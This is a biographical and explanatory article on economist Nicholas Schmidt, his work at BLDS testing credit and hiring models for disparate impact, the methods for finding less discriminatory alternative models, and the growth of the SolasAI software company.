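# Nicholas Schmidt: from economics consulting at BLDS to founding SolasAI

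## Who is Nicholas Schmidt, and how did he come to work on discrimination in lending and hiring?

Nicholas Schmidt is an American economics consultant who tests credit, insurance and hiring models for discrimination. He leads the artificial intelligence practice at BLDS, LLC, a consulting firm in Philadelphia, and founded SolasAI, which sells software for the same work. Companies hire him to find out whether a model produces worse results for a protected class, meaning a group that shares a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. If it does, he checks whether a fairer model would work about as well.

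Small choices in the design of such a model can matter a good deal to someone applying for a loan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2024), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Schmidt gave the example of a model that predicts mortgage delinquency. A data scientist, not an algorithm, has to decide whether delinquency means 60 or 90 days without payment. Some borrowers with insecure incomes fall behind and later catch up, and the 60-day definition may deny them a loan they would otherwise get.

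### Education and early career

Schmidt earned a B.S. in economics, with high honors, from George Mason University in 2001 and an MBA from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business in 2011, with concentrations in econometrics, statistics and finance. These details appear in a National Fair Housing Alliance speaker profile and in *Nicholas Schmidt*, a staff page from the consulting firm Global Economics Group, which lists him as a principal in Philadelphia. The two profiles share most of their wording, so they probably come from a single text and count as one source. The press release announcing his arrival at BLDS (BLDS, 2014) also mentions the Chicago MBA.

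The only source for his first jobs is *Nick Schmidt*, an unsigned profile on The Org, a site that collects company staff lists. According to the profile, he worked at Chicago Partners from 2001 to 2004 as a research analyst, associate and director. In 2004 he was a member of Chicago Alternative Investment Partners and its senior quantitative analyst, and designed a non-linear optimization algorithm for dividing money among investments. From 2004 to 2008 he worked as an independent consultant, advising a company that developed carbon sequestration projects. He was then at Navigant Economics from 2008 to 2014, rising from associate director to principal. If the dates are right, he earned the MBA while working there.

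Only the end of this sequence is well confirmed. BLDS named Navigant Economics as his previous employer and gave his title there as director. The years before 2008 fit loosely with how he has described himself since. *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and FICO's Role* (2021), a white paper by Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens on the best-known American credit score, credits him in its author notes with over twenty years of work combining law, regulation and statistics. Twenty years earlier was 2001, the year of his first degree and the Chicago Partners job. But he reaches that total only by counting his years in asset allocation and carbon, work that seems to have had little to do with discrimination law.

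### BLDS and its founder

Schmidt joined BLDS as a director in July 2014, when the firm opened a Chicago office. He came with Brendan Burke, a mathematician and former managing director at Navigant Economics, who was to run the office. Both had a background in litigation support, providing calculations and expert analysis to the parties in lawsuits. BLDS expected them to advise on class-action certification, liability in employment-discrimination claims, wage-and-hour disputes and economic damages. Discrimination was therefore one part of a general practice and concerned employment, with credit becoming prominent only later.

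The firm had a longer history with the subject. In the 2014 release, BLDS said its experts had advised law firms and their clients for nearly 40 years and had given evidence on matters including hiring, promotion, pay, layoffs, credit discrimination and insurance. Courts had also appointed them as neutral experts. BLDS did some of this work before any lawsuit. A company planning layoffs, for example, could have BLDS calculate how the cuts would affect different groups, then change the plan to lower its legal risk. Schmidt's later testing of credit models also happens before a decision takes effect.

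In a short description titled *SolasAI*, FinRegLab, a research organization that studies financial technology, credits BLDS with extensive experience applying statistics to credit and marketing decisions under anti-discrimination law, and mentions clients in insurance and healthcare. In *Beyond Measurement* (2022), a set of slides for a workshop on AI bias, Schmidt wrote that the lenders BLDS advises on fair lending (the law and practice that forbid discrimination in credit) account for over 70% of the credit cards issued in the United States. This is the firm's own figure, and it reflects the size of the clients but does not show how many of their models BLDS has tested. Financial Health Network's short profile, *Nicholas Schmidt*, adds that he regularly advises regulatory agencies but does not name any.

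Bernard Siskin, a statistician, founded BLDS and led it when Schmidt arrived. According to his biography in the 2021 white paper, Siskin had testified in more than 200 cases, for plaintiffs and for defendants, and had consulted for the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Labor Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Court records confirm that he testified for both sides, and they show what this kind of statistician does.

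### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for example by using race as an input to a credit model. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral produces worse results for a protected class. Schmidt and Stephens (2019) explained in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* that a lender's model is illegal if it includes a protected trait, but may be legal if its inputs merely correlate with one. The legality of the second kind of model depends on whether it meets a legitimate business need and whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need as well.

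The second idea goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The employer required intelligence tests and a certain level of education for its jobs. It could not show that the tests reasonably measured job performance, and the Court rejected them. In her dissent in a later case about firefighters, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called *Griggs* "pathmarking" and credited it with explaining why disparate impact is central to enforcing Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Brodin quotes her dissent at the start of *Ricci v DeStefano*, a law review article on that case.

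Out of this line of cases came a three-step procedure, the burden-shifting test. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *United States of America v. Consolidated City of Jacksonville* (2015) sets it out in its employment form:

1. The plaintiff shows, with statistics, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to produce a legitimate, non-discriminatory business objective that the practice serves.
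3. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative without the discriminatory effect would have served the objective equally well.

Schmidt and Stephens word the third step slightly more softly for credit, describing an alternative that "reasonably achieves" the same objective. The difference between "equally" and "reasonably" matters in practice because a fairer model often predicts a little less accurately than the original.

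In the Jacksonville case, the Justice Department and others challenged ten promotion exams in the city's fire department. The city and the firefighters' union asked the judge to exclude Siskin's testimony. The judge refused and found that the plaintiffs had established the first step of their case for nine of the ten exams.

Siskin had less success as an expert for the defense. Bjork and Kappelman, writing on an employment-law blog, describe a 2011 appeal over a New Jersey fire department, North Hudson, that hired only residents of five towns. In more than a decade it had hired two African-American firefighters. The plaintiffs' expert estimated, from the share of African-Americans in protective-service jobs across the surrounding counties, that the number should have been closer to 65. The department objected that the comparison area was too wide, but Siskin offered no analysis to support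 a narrower one. The appeals court concluded that his report helped the plaintiffs, because it showed that many qualified African-Americans lived just outside the five towns. The department also lost on the second step, because living in one of the towns had no bearing on whether someone could fight fires.

Federal agencies have now largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Berry, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026), reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims, as had other agencies under the Trump administration. The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three long-standing protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced a lawsuit against those changes on October 29 in *Trump Administration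 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Some states are moving the other way. Place, in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026), reported that California's legislators had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing.

### Measuring a disparity

The first step of the test needs a number, and the one that Schmidt's field uses most readily is the adverse impact ratio (AIR). It divides the protected group's rate of favorable outcomes by the comparison group's rate. Suppose that a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and approves 390 in the protected group and 600 in the other:

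AIR = (390 / 1,000) ÷ (600 / 1,000) = 0.39 ÷ 0.60 = 0.65

A ratio of 1.0 would mean equal rates. At 0.65, members of the protected group get loans about two-thirds as often as everyone else.

In employment, the conventional threshold is 0.80, known as the four-fifths rule. Under a federal regulation on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender above would have needed 480 approvals in the protected group, 90 more than it made, to reach that threshold. Courts call this a rule of thumb, and a case in which Siskin was the federal government's expert shows why they do not rely on it alone.

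In *United States of America v. City of New York*, Judge Garaufis (2009) ruled on two written exams that the city used from 1999 to 2007 to choose new firefighters. The figures below show the pass rates from the ruling and Siskin's calculations of how far each gap was from what chance would produce.

| Exam | Group | Pass rate | White pass rate | AIR | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
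| 7029 | Black | 60.3% | 89.9% | 0.67 | 33.9 |
| 7029 | Hispanic | 76.7% | 89.9% | 0.85 | 17.4 |
| 2043 | Black | 85.4% | 97.2% | 0.88 | 21.8 |
| 2043 | Hispanic | 92.8% | 97.2% | 0.95 | 10.5 |

Only the first row falls below four-fifths, but all four gaps are far too large to be luck. Standard deviations here measure how far a result is from what chance alone would be expected to produce, and the federal appeals court for New York looks for about two. The city accepted the arithmetic but challenged the assumptions behind this kind of test, and lost. Garaufis found that both exams had a significant adverse impact and that the city had not shown that the exams picked better firefighters.

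The ratio gives the size of a gap, and the standard deviations show how unlikely it is that chance produced it. With thousands of test takers, even a modest gap will easily be statistically significant, which is a reason to look at both measures.

The result also depends on what counts as a favorable outcome. The city hired from the top of a ranked list, and for exam 2043 it never reached the bottom. Siskin argued that people who had passed but ranked too low to be considered had "effectively failed". Counting them as failures cut the pass rate to 70.3% for white candidates and 41.5% for black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The official pass mark had given a ratio of 0.88. Schmidt's example of 60 or 90 days of missed payments involves a similar choice.

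Siskin also estimated that the city would have appointed 114 more black firefighters from exam 7029 if black and white candidates had passed at the same rate. The estimate assumes that those who failed would have done as well as similar candidates in the later stages, including the physical test. The city disputed this assumption but not the calculation.

### The turn to machine learning

All of this applies even to simple tools, such as a hiring exam with a pass mark or a traditional credit model with a short list of inputs and fixed weights. The legal test is the same for machine-learning models, which find their own rules in data, but it is much harder to see where a disparity in their results comes from.

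Schmidt seems to have taken up the new methods in 2018, about seventeen years into his career. The Org lists two certificates from the online course provider Coursera, one in neural networks and deep learning from August of that year and one in improving deep neural networks from September. The second course covered hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control how a model learns) and regularization (penalties that discourage solutions the model's builder does not want). In a 2019 article, Schmidt and Bryce Stephens, a BLDS colleague and former CFPB economist, presented both techniques as ways to make a credit model less discriminatory. He may well have known some of this before the courses, since an optimization algorithm for asset allocation draws on related mathematics, and the certificates are weak evidence of when he learned it.

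His title changed soon afterwards. The Org dates his leadership of the AI practice at BLDS from 2019, and the article from that year names him as AI Practice Leader. An undated Meetup page for a panel on machine learning in regulated industries lists him as "Director and Head of the AI/ML Innovation Practice", but his biography on the same page calls him a partner. In his Senate testimony, Schmidt said that a passion for the fair use of AI had driven his career. This fairly describes the years since 2018. Before then, his known jobs were as an economist working on lawsuits, apart from a period in investment and another in carbon projects.

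## How does he test a model for discrimination and find a fairer one?

Schmidt's method, which he and Stephens described in their 2019 article, follows the burden-shifting test, except that one team takes the roles of both the plaintiff and the lender. The analysts usually review the model after the lender has built it but before it goes into use.

The reviewers start from a baseline model that the lender's data scientists built without using race, ethnicity or sex. The reviewers need this information to compare outcomes between groups, but lenders outside the mortgage business seldom have it on file. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the field, reports that lenders typically estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method the CFPB had described in a white paper.

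### Outcomes first, then variables

If outcomes differ materially between groups, the reviewers next examine the business justification. This is nearly a formality for a bank's model as a whole, because the bank's own model risk staff will already have checked that it predicts default to some minimum standard. The reviewers look more closely at the individual variables, and the lender has to remove any without a good enough justification.

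One of the article's examples shows why a variable's ability to predict default may not be enough to justify using it. A study of a German online retailer found that people who used their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default. Schmidt and Stephens guessed that many of these were work addresses, so the variable partly identified people with jobs. If so, an employed person who applied from a personal address would look riskier than they were. Anyone who learned of the rule could also get around it by opening a new email account in a few minutes. And a lender must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, but "your name was not part of your email address" gives them no idea what to fix. Repeated overdrafts may not cause default directly either, but an applicant can see the connection and do something about it.

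### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Analysts can look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) to a traditional statistical model only by adding or dropping variables. If one credit score causes most of the disparity, they might try replacing it with a different type of score. With machine learning, they can also change an algorithm's hyperparameters, such as the number of decision trees it combines, which shifts the predictions slightly. Schmidt and Stephens wrote that this had produced a less discriminatory model in "many (but not all)" cases, but they gave no counts.

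Two other techniques work while the model is learning. In adversarial de-biasing, one model predicts default and a second tries to work out each applicant's race, sex or age from those predictions. Training rewards the first model for predicting default well and for leaving the second with little to go on, which weakens the influence of variables that correlate strongly with a protected trait. Regularization does something similar with a single model, by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that the model tries to minimize. Schmidt and Stephens described it in words, but a simple version would be:

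total penalty = prediction error + λ × disparity

Here λ is a weight that the model's builder chooses. The article illustrates the idea with made-up figures for a model that has to pick a credit-score cutoff. A cutoff of 600 classifies 75% of people correctly as defaulters or non-defaulters, with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.65. A cutoff of 700 gets 73% right, and the AIR rises to 0.79. If disparity is taken as 1 − AIR, the two penalties are:

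cutoff of 600: 0.25 + 0.35λ

cutoff of 700: 0.27 + 0.21λ

The two cutoffs score equally when λ is 0.02 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.14. With a smaller λ the algorithm keeps the cutoff of 600, and with a larger one it moves to 700. Schmidt and Stephens thought the trade was probably worth making, but someone at the lender still has to choose λ and so decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

The figures are a little unrealistic for credit scores. When a protected group scores lower on average, a higher pass mark usually makes the ratio worse, as it did when Siskin applied a stricter definition of passing to the New York firefighter exam. A real lender that raised its cutoff from 600 to 700 would probably see its ratio worsen too. The example still illustrates the trade-off, though 0.79 is just short of the four-fifths threshold used in employment.

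Explainable AI, meaning methods that show how much each input contributes to a prediction, can help analysts find the variables behind a disparity. In their 2021 review, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, Hall, Cox and four co-authors, including Schmidt, suggested removing variables that add little accuracy but a lot of disparity, and bringing in important variables that add less disparity.

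### Picking from the candidates

A search of this kind produces many models, most of which a lender can discard because another model is both more accurate and fairer. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, along which a lender can gain fairness only by losing accuracy, or vice versa. In the cutoff example, 600 and 700 would both be on the frontier, but a model with 72% accuracy and an AIR of 0.70 would not, because the cutoff of 700 is both more accurate and fairer.

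Schmidt used this idea in August 2022 at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In his slides, he conceded that lenders compete, and that a small drop in accuracy may cause large relative losses. He argued that each organization should still do the best it can, which in practice means getting onto the frontier and then choosing a point there.

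Schmidt describes a model pipeline with six steps, and the search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) is the fifth. Before the search, a company limits the data available to modelers and reviews the data and the model's intended use for legal, ethical and reputational risk. It also keeps out protected-class data unless its use is justified and legal. It then tests for disparate impact and, if necessary, for variables that stand in for a protected trait. After the search, the company watches for drift, especially in how people use the model.

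Several of the pitfalls he listed concern measurement, including measuring disparity at a cutoff that no lender uses. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of default is below 10%, and 500 of 1,000 protected applicants and 700 of 1,000 others qualify. The adverse impact ratio is 0.71. An analyst who leaves the software's cutoff at 50% might count 980 and 990 approvals and report a ratio of 0.99. Schmidt advised against using 50% unless the lender makes loans to people who are as likely to default as to repay.

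He also warned against becoming too attached to one model, for instance by treating a gain of 0.001 in AUC as meaningful. (AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking.) He added that the credit model may be a small part of the problem. The lending process can be unfair even with a fair model, because earlier decisions about where to advertise and whom to contact affect who applies.

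### Conflicting measures of fairness

A common objection is that nobody can make a model fair when the definitions of fairness contradict each other. Schmidt and Stephens went through the best-known proof of this, by Kleinberg and colleagues, in the 2019 article. The proof covers three properties that a risk score might have. Calibration means that if the model gives people a 20% chance of default, 20% of them do default, in every group. The other two are forms of balance. One requires people who repay to have the same average score in every group, and the other requires the same for people who default.

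A short calculation shows why a score can rarely have all three. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its defaulters and y the average score of those who repay. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its default rate:

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side of the second equation is also the same. The right side differs if one group defaults more often. The equation can then hold for both groups only if prediction is perfect, with x at 1 and y at 0. Equal approval rates, the ideal behind the AIR, also conflict with these properties when default rates differ.

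Schmidt does not dispute any of this. In his NIST slides he called it "The Measurement Problem as Pretext" and asked whether it meant that discrimination should continue. He answered "Of course not" and told companies to rely on common sense and existing public policy. Hall and colleagues gave a more specific legal answer, which is that academic work has concentrated on balancing error rates, but regulators and courts have generally looked at differences in favorable outcomes, whatever the underlying default rates. A lender that chose its model on error rates alone could make those differences worse.

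This is a reasonable answer for a lender that must comply with American law, but it does not show that approval rates are the right thing to compare. The conflict is also less severe for Schmidt's method than for some others, because an LDA search looks for a smaller gap among models that work about as well and does not aim for equal rates.

### Is the remedy disparate treatment?

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some de-biasing methods use race to build the model, and a lender may not use race to make credit decisions. Hall and colleagues wrote that this ban arguably applies even if the lender is trying to make its decisions fairer, and that methods that need protected-class data in training are unlikely to be acceptable. Adversarial de-biasing needs this data because its second model has to learn to recognize each group. Methods that penalize disparity also need it.

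Schmidt therefore seems to have become more cautious between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, he and Stephens presented both techniques as options for lenders without raising this problem. The 2021 review instead favored searches over variables and hyperparameters, as natural extensions of what lenders already did. It showed results for a realistic lending model from an evolutionary search, which generates new candidates from the best earlier ones. Several of the resulting models had less disparate impact and about the same performance, and none used protected-class data as an input.

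Even this kind of search uses race to compare the finished models. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that this is lawful because no decision about an individual depends on race. Lenders are less sure what the law allows. In interviews by Black and colleagues (2026), an engineer said that lawyers had approved a search that used demographic data only to score models after training. A lawyer at another institution described a cap on how often modelers could run a bias test, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work the demographic data back into the model.

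Caution can also mean passing up a better method. One engineer in the same interviews had used an adversarial method and found it far more effective than removing variables one at a time.

### What outside research supports

Schmidt writes in his slides that a fairer model of similar quality can almost always be found. This claim is based on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can be equally accurate. If a model is right about eight out of ten applicants, there are 45 different pairs of people it could be wrong about, and each pair may give a different gap in approvals between men and women. Black and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a search will almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, and that the law should require companies to search for one. They were more cautious about the size of the improvement. A model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to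 redistribute them, and nobody knows in advance which changes will help most.

Their real-world example was Upstart, an online lending platform whose model used data on borrowers' education. Schmidt and Stephens had cited it in 2019 as a success for machine learning, since the CFPB had reported 27% more approvals than under a traditional model and interest rates 16% lower on average. In December 2020 Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to have an independent monitor test the model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax's final report on that work, describes lower approval rates for Black applicants and what the monitor believed was a viable alternative model with a smaller gap. Siskin led a team from BLDS on the monitorship, so the main practical evidence for the method comes partly from Schmidt's own firm.

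Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations of its monitor, Relman Colfax, but rejected the monitor's standard for how accurate an alternative model has to be. Any estimate of a model's performance is uncertain, and Relman Colfax would have accepted an alternative whose performance fell within the baseline model's range of uncertainty. Upstart said this would compromise accuracy too much. Relman Colfax was not persuaded, but admitted that a court might demand equal measured performance, in which case lenders would rarely have to adopt an alternative.

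The law doesn't specify how much worse a fairer alternative may perform. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on unfair and deceptive practices, lists three rules of thumb that lenders use. An alternative may be one or two percentage points worse than the baseline, may fall within the baseline's confidence interval, or may only need to beat an earlier version of the lender's own model. Some lenders allow no loss. One person told Black and colleagues that modelers would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful, which is a thousandth of the change Schmidt had warned about.

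Computer scientists have tried to make the search more exact. Gillis and colleagues treated it as an optimization problem for linear models, using a solver to reduce disparity while limiting both kinds of error. The solver works on a fixed set of data, so the gain may not carry over to new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, showed how serious this problem could be in court with a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone in the later data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless for lending. They concluded that numbers alone cannot define an LDA, and that courts also need a standard of reasonableness that would consider, for example, how complex the alternative is compared with the original.

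Laufer and colleagues also proved that the general search problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case efficiently. They did not think this would stop lenders in practice. In some of their tests on real data, randomly generated alternatives reduced disparity on new cases, sometimes with no trade-off. A lender still has to decide when it has searched enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which the lender keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost of another one.

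Most lenders have not got this far. In the 2026 interviews, firms usually dropped one variable at a time and retrained the model, which Schmidt and Stephens had described seven years earlier as the limit of traditional statistics. A few firms built thousands of candidate models. The sample included no small lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices generously. A firm that finds a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) may still not use it, because executives can decide that it costs too much and accept the legal risk. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without that risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B.

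### Explainable models and the FICO score

Much of Schmidt's other published work is about making models easier to understand. His most frequent co-author on this subject is Patrick Hall, a data scientist at George Washington University. He wrote a workshop paper, *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), with Hall and Navdeep Gill. *A responsible machine learning workflow* (2020), a longer article by Gill, Hall, Kim Montgomery and Schmidt, came out of a collaboration between BLDS and H2O.ai, a machine-learning software company.

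The article tests two kinds of model whose design makes them easier to explain. A monotonic gradient boosting machine combines many decision trees, but the builder fixes the direction in which an input can move the prediction, so that, say, more debt never lowers the estimated risk. An explainable neural network splits its calculation into small parts that an analyst can plot one by one. The task was to predict which mortgages would be high-priced, using public loan data. H2O.ai's *Summary of a Responsible Machine Learning Workflow* gives these results:

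| Model | Accuracy | AIR, Black to white | False-positive ratio, Black to white | AIR, female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic gradient boosting | 76.5% | 0.776 | 2.10 | 0.948 |
| Explainable neural network | 86.9% | 0.743 | 2.45 | 0.955 |

The explainable neural network was no less accurate than an ordinary one, which reached 86.5%. The monotonic model was three points less accurate than its unconstrained version. Neither result is much evidence of fairness. The more accurate model had the larger racial gap, and wrongly marked Black borrowers as high-priced about two and a half times as often as white borrowers. According to the summary, it is unclear whether such models help with fairness in general. They may still help reviewers find the cause of a gap and help lenders give rejected applicants accurate reasons.

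The 2021 white paper on the FICO score is more conservative about machine learning. By then Stephens had moved to Bates White, another consulting firm. Siskin and colleagues judged the score to be free of proxies for protected groups and unbiased in its predictions, and found that many newer machine-learning methods raised concerns about opacity and fair lending that the score did not. They approved of FICO's practice of using machine learning to help identify useful variables and having people build the final model. FICO distributes the paper, but its summary and promotional page don't state who commissioned it.

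The finding of no bias depends on the definition of fairness. The tests compared people with the same likelihood of repayment and found that members of protected groups did not score lower. That is close to calibration, and is compatible with a large gap in approval rates. The summary acknowledges that some protected groups have lower scores overall. But on the page where it offers the paper by Siskin and colleagues, FICO leaves out the condition of equal likelihood and claims that the model does not score people in protected groups lower than the population as a whole.

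## How did SolasAI grow out of BLDS, and what does he do at each now?

Schmidt's work for BLDS clients led to the SolasAI software, according to his National Fair Housing Alliance profile. FinRegLab says BLDS established both the product and the company, and that many BLDS clients use the software.

Larry Bradley joined BLDS in 2020 as chief operating officer of "Project CML", according to The Org's *Larry Bradley*, and took the same job at SolasAI in 2021, so Project CML was probably an earlier name for the product. He had previously run information technology at Georgetown University, advised companies at the research firm Gartner, and managed data and software teams at REAN Cloud and Hitachi Vantara.

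SolasAI became a separate company in May 2021 and has a staff of ten, according to *SolasAI, Inc*, a profile on the startup website Gust. The profile doesn't name the chairman but describes him as the founder of BLDS who has testified in more than 200 cases, so he must be Siskin. It credits Schmidt with creating the method behind the product and lists BLDS as one of the partners through which SolasAI finds customers. The BLDS AI practice also uses the software heavily.

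In a press release about a partnership, SolasAI (2023) also claimed an earlier start, dating the product's development to 2016. That was two years before Schmidt took his online courses in neural networks and three years before BLDS had an AI practice leader. The company may be counting older statistical tools that BLDS used in its consulting.

### What the software does

The software lets a customer's own staff do much of what BLDS consultants would otherwise do for them. CIOReview (2022), a trade magazine, described the process in a profile of the company that October:

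1. The customer loads the details of a finished model, and the software tests its results for disparities. If it finds none, the customer documents the test and stops there.
2. If there is a problem, explainable AI traces it to particular variables and shows how much the model's accuracy depends on them.
3. The software searches for alternative models with less disparity and similar quality.
4. Modelers, compliance staff and business owners compare the alternatives with the original and choose one. The software produces a record of the work.

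The magazine describes the third step as finding the least discriminatory and highest-quality algorithm. Usually no single model is both, so people must choose in the fourth step, and they may keep the original model. A lender that does so will have a written record of the fairer model it rejected, and a plaintiff who obtained that record could use it in the last step of the burden-shifting test.

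SolasAI offers a free library for testing and a paid one that adds the explanations, the search and a full report. It put the free library's code online in October 2022 (SolasAI, 2022). In the instructions, SolasAI says that many good free libraries already exist and encourages people to try them. It promotes its own on the grounds that its measures, such as the adverse impact ratio, match what regulators and courts expect. In September 2023, the company announced an update that it said cut the time to produce results from 48 hours to within one hour (SolasAI, 2023). Schmidt said that only the five largest banks could build something similar, and presented the product as a way for smaller lenders to catch up.

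### An outside test

An independent evaluation by FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, included SolasAI. It studied tools from seven technology companies and some open-source tools. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* covers the study's work on less discriminatory alternatives. The companies recommended alternatives to two kinds of credit model, logistic regression (a traditional statistical method) and XGBoost (a machine-learning method that combines decision trees). The researchers then ran test data through the alternatives and compared their adverse impact ratios and accuracy, measured by AUC.

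Three of the methods searched automatically for alternatives, and three dropped variables that seemed to drive the disparity. Dropping variables did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions much worse. The automated searches could improve fairness, though they sometimes reduced accuracy, and none was best for every type of model and every measure.

This is good evidence for the kind of search that SolasAI sells and against removing one variable at a time, which is still common among lenders. It does not show that SolasAI does this search better than its competitors, because the summary identifies the results by method, not by company. The full study also dates from 2022, before the company's current products, and no outside researcher appears to have published a test of those.

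### Partners and new products

SolasAI has relied on other firms to reach customers. In April 2023 it connected its software to Fairly AI's platform, which tracks a company's AI policies, controls and test results. In June it announced a partnership with Capco, a financial industry consulting firm owned by Wipro. Capco (2023) claimed that compliance work that had taken four to eight weeks would now take a few days. Neither partner published data to support its claims about speed.

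The company also recruited advisers from the industries it sells to. In June 2023, it named five (SolasAI, 2023), including Brian Hughes, a former chief risk officer in the credit card business, and Ben Cox, who had worked at H2O.ai. Cox is probably the same Cox who wrote the 2021 fair-lending review with Hall and Schmidt. In July 2026, the company added Stephen Hicks, who had overseen fairness risk for all credit products at one of the five largest American banks (SolasAI, 2026).

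Hiring became a second market when New York City began to require audits. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses automated tools to help make hiring or promotion decisions must complete a bias audit within the year before using them, and must notify candidates. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the rule took effect on July 5, 2023. SolasAI had added the law's metrics to its software the month before. Employers must also publish the results, which carries legal risk. Fisher Phillips' *NYC's AI Anti-Bias Law Is Almost Here*, a notice for a webinar with a SolasAI expert, warned that an audit could expose an employer to discrimination claims.

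Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, later built a service around this risk with BLDS and SolasAI. The announcement by Fisher Phillips has no date, but it was online by March 2026. The three firms divide the work as follows:

- BLDS carries out the technical audit of an employer's AI tools and recommends improvements. It can also audit a vendor's tool if the vendor's own audit is not good enough.
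- Fisher Phillips reviews vendors' audits and writes a legal memo on what the employer must do.
- SolasAI's software supports repeat audits once or twice a year.

The law firm promotes the audits as a defense in employment-discrimination lawsuits. The audits are a partial return to the work BLDS hired Schmidt for in 2014, although he now tests an employer's software before anyone sues.

SolasAI's newer products extend its work to models already in use. Illumination, launched on March 31, 2026, checks models for declining accuracy and new disparities and lets customers set alerts based on their own policies, according to TechIntelPro's *SolasAI Launches Illumination for Advanced AI Model Monitoring* (2026). Illumination also includes an AI agent that works under human control. The main testing product is now called Beacon, and a third product, the Intelligent Trust Center, keeps a shared record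 for risk and compliance staff.

The last step of Schmidt's pipeline is monitoring for disparities, which can grow even if nobody changes the model. For example, when a lender launches a model, it might approve 510 of 1,000 protected applicants and 600 of 1,000 others, a ratio of approval rates of 0.85. If the lender then advertises in new places and attracts different applicants, the same model might approve 420 of 1,000 protected applicants and 600 of 1,000 others, which lowers the ratio to 0.70.

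Also in 2026, SolasAI became a founding member of PACT AI, a coalition of businesses, technical specialists, insurers and civil-society groups that wants common standards for checking AI systems. MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards* lists a larger market for AI verification among the coalition's first priorities. SolasAI would benefit directly from such a market.

### Schmidt's titles

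Schmidt ran SolasAI at first, then moved to its technology side. He made the change between October 2022 and April 2023, according to the dated sources, which include his December 2023 speaker profile for the AI Summit New York.

| Date | Source | Schmidt | Bradley |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Schmidt's slides | Chief executive of SolasAI; AI practice leader at BLDS | – |
| October 2022 | CIOReview | Chief executive | Chief operating officer |
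| April 2023 | SolasAI release | – | Chief executive |
| September 2023 | SolasAI release | Co-founder; chief technology and innovation officer | Chief executive |
| December 2023 | AI Summit New York | Founder and chief technology officer; AI practice leader at BLDS | – |
| March 2026 | TechIntelPro | – | Co-founder and chief executive |
| July 2026 | SolasAI release | – | Co-founder and chief executive |

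Some undated profiles are out of date. Financial Health Network still lists Schmidt as chief executive. His page on The Org shows the technology title at the top, but the text below describes him as chief executive since 2021.

Schmidt's current role is clearer at BLDS than at SolasAI. The Fisher Phillips announcement, the most recent to quote him, gives his title as director and AI practice lead at BLDS. It mentions no role for him at SolasAI and quotes Bradley on that company's behalf. SolasAI's 2026 announcements also quote Bradley and leave Schmidt out. His last known title there is chief technology and innovation officer, which some sources shorten to chief technology officer. He may still hold it, but the evidence is about three years old.

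The sources also differ on who founded the company. Schmidt appears as both founder and co-founder, sometimes within a few months, and the company described Bradley as a co-founder only in later publicity. These descriptions are compatible with FinRegLab's account that BLDS set up the company, since both men worked at BLDS at the time.

### How many companies use it

SolasAI's best-known claim is that more than half of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest American companies by revenue, use its work. Its April and September 2023 releases describe the company as "used by" these firms, while the Capco announcement and the July 2026 release describe them as using its "methodologies". The second version is easier to believe of a company with about ten employees, because it could include firms that only ever hired BLDS. None of the releases names the companies.

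SolasAI also seems to borrow from BLDS in its claims about experience. When it was two years old, it advertised 45 years of experience, the same figure BLDS gives for itself. By 2026 it was claiming more than 75 years of "collective expertise", presumably by adding up its people's careers.

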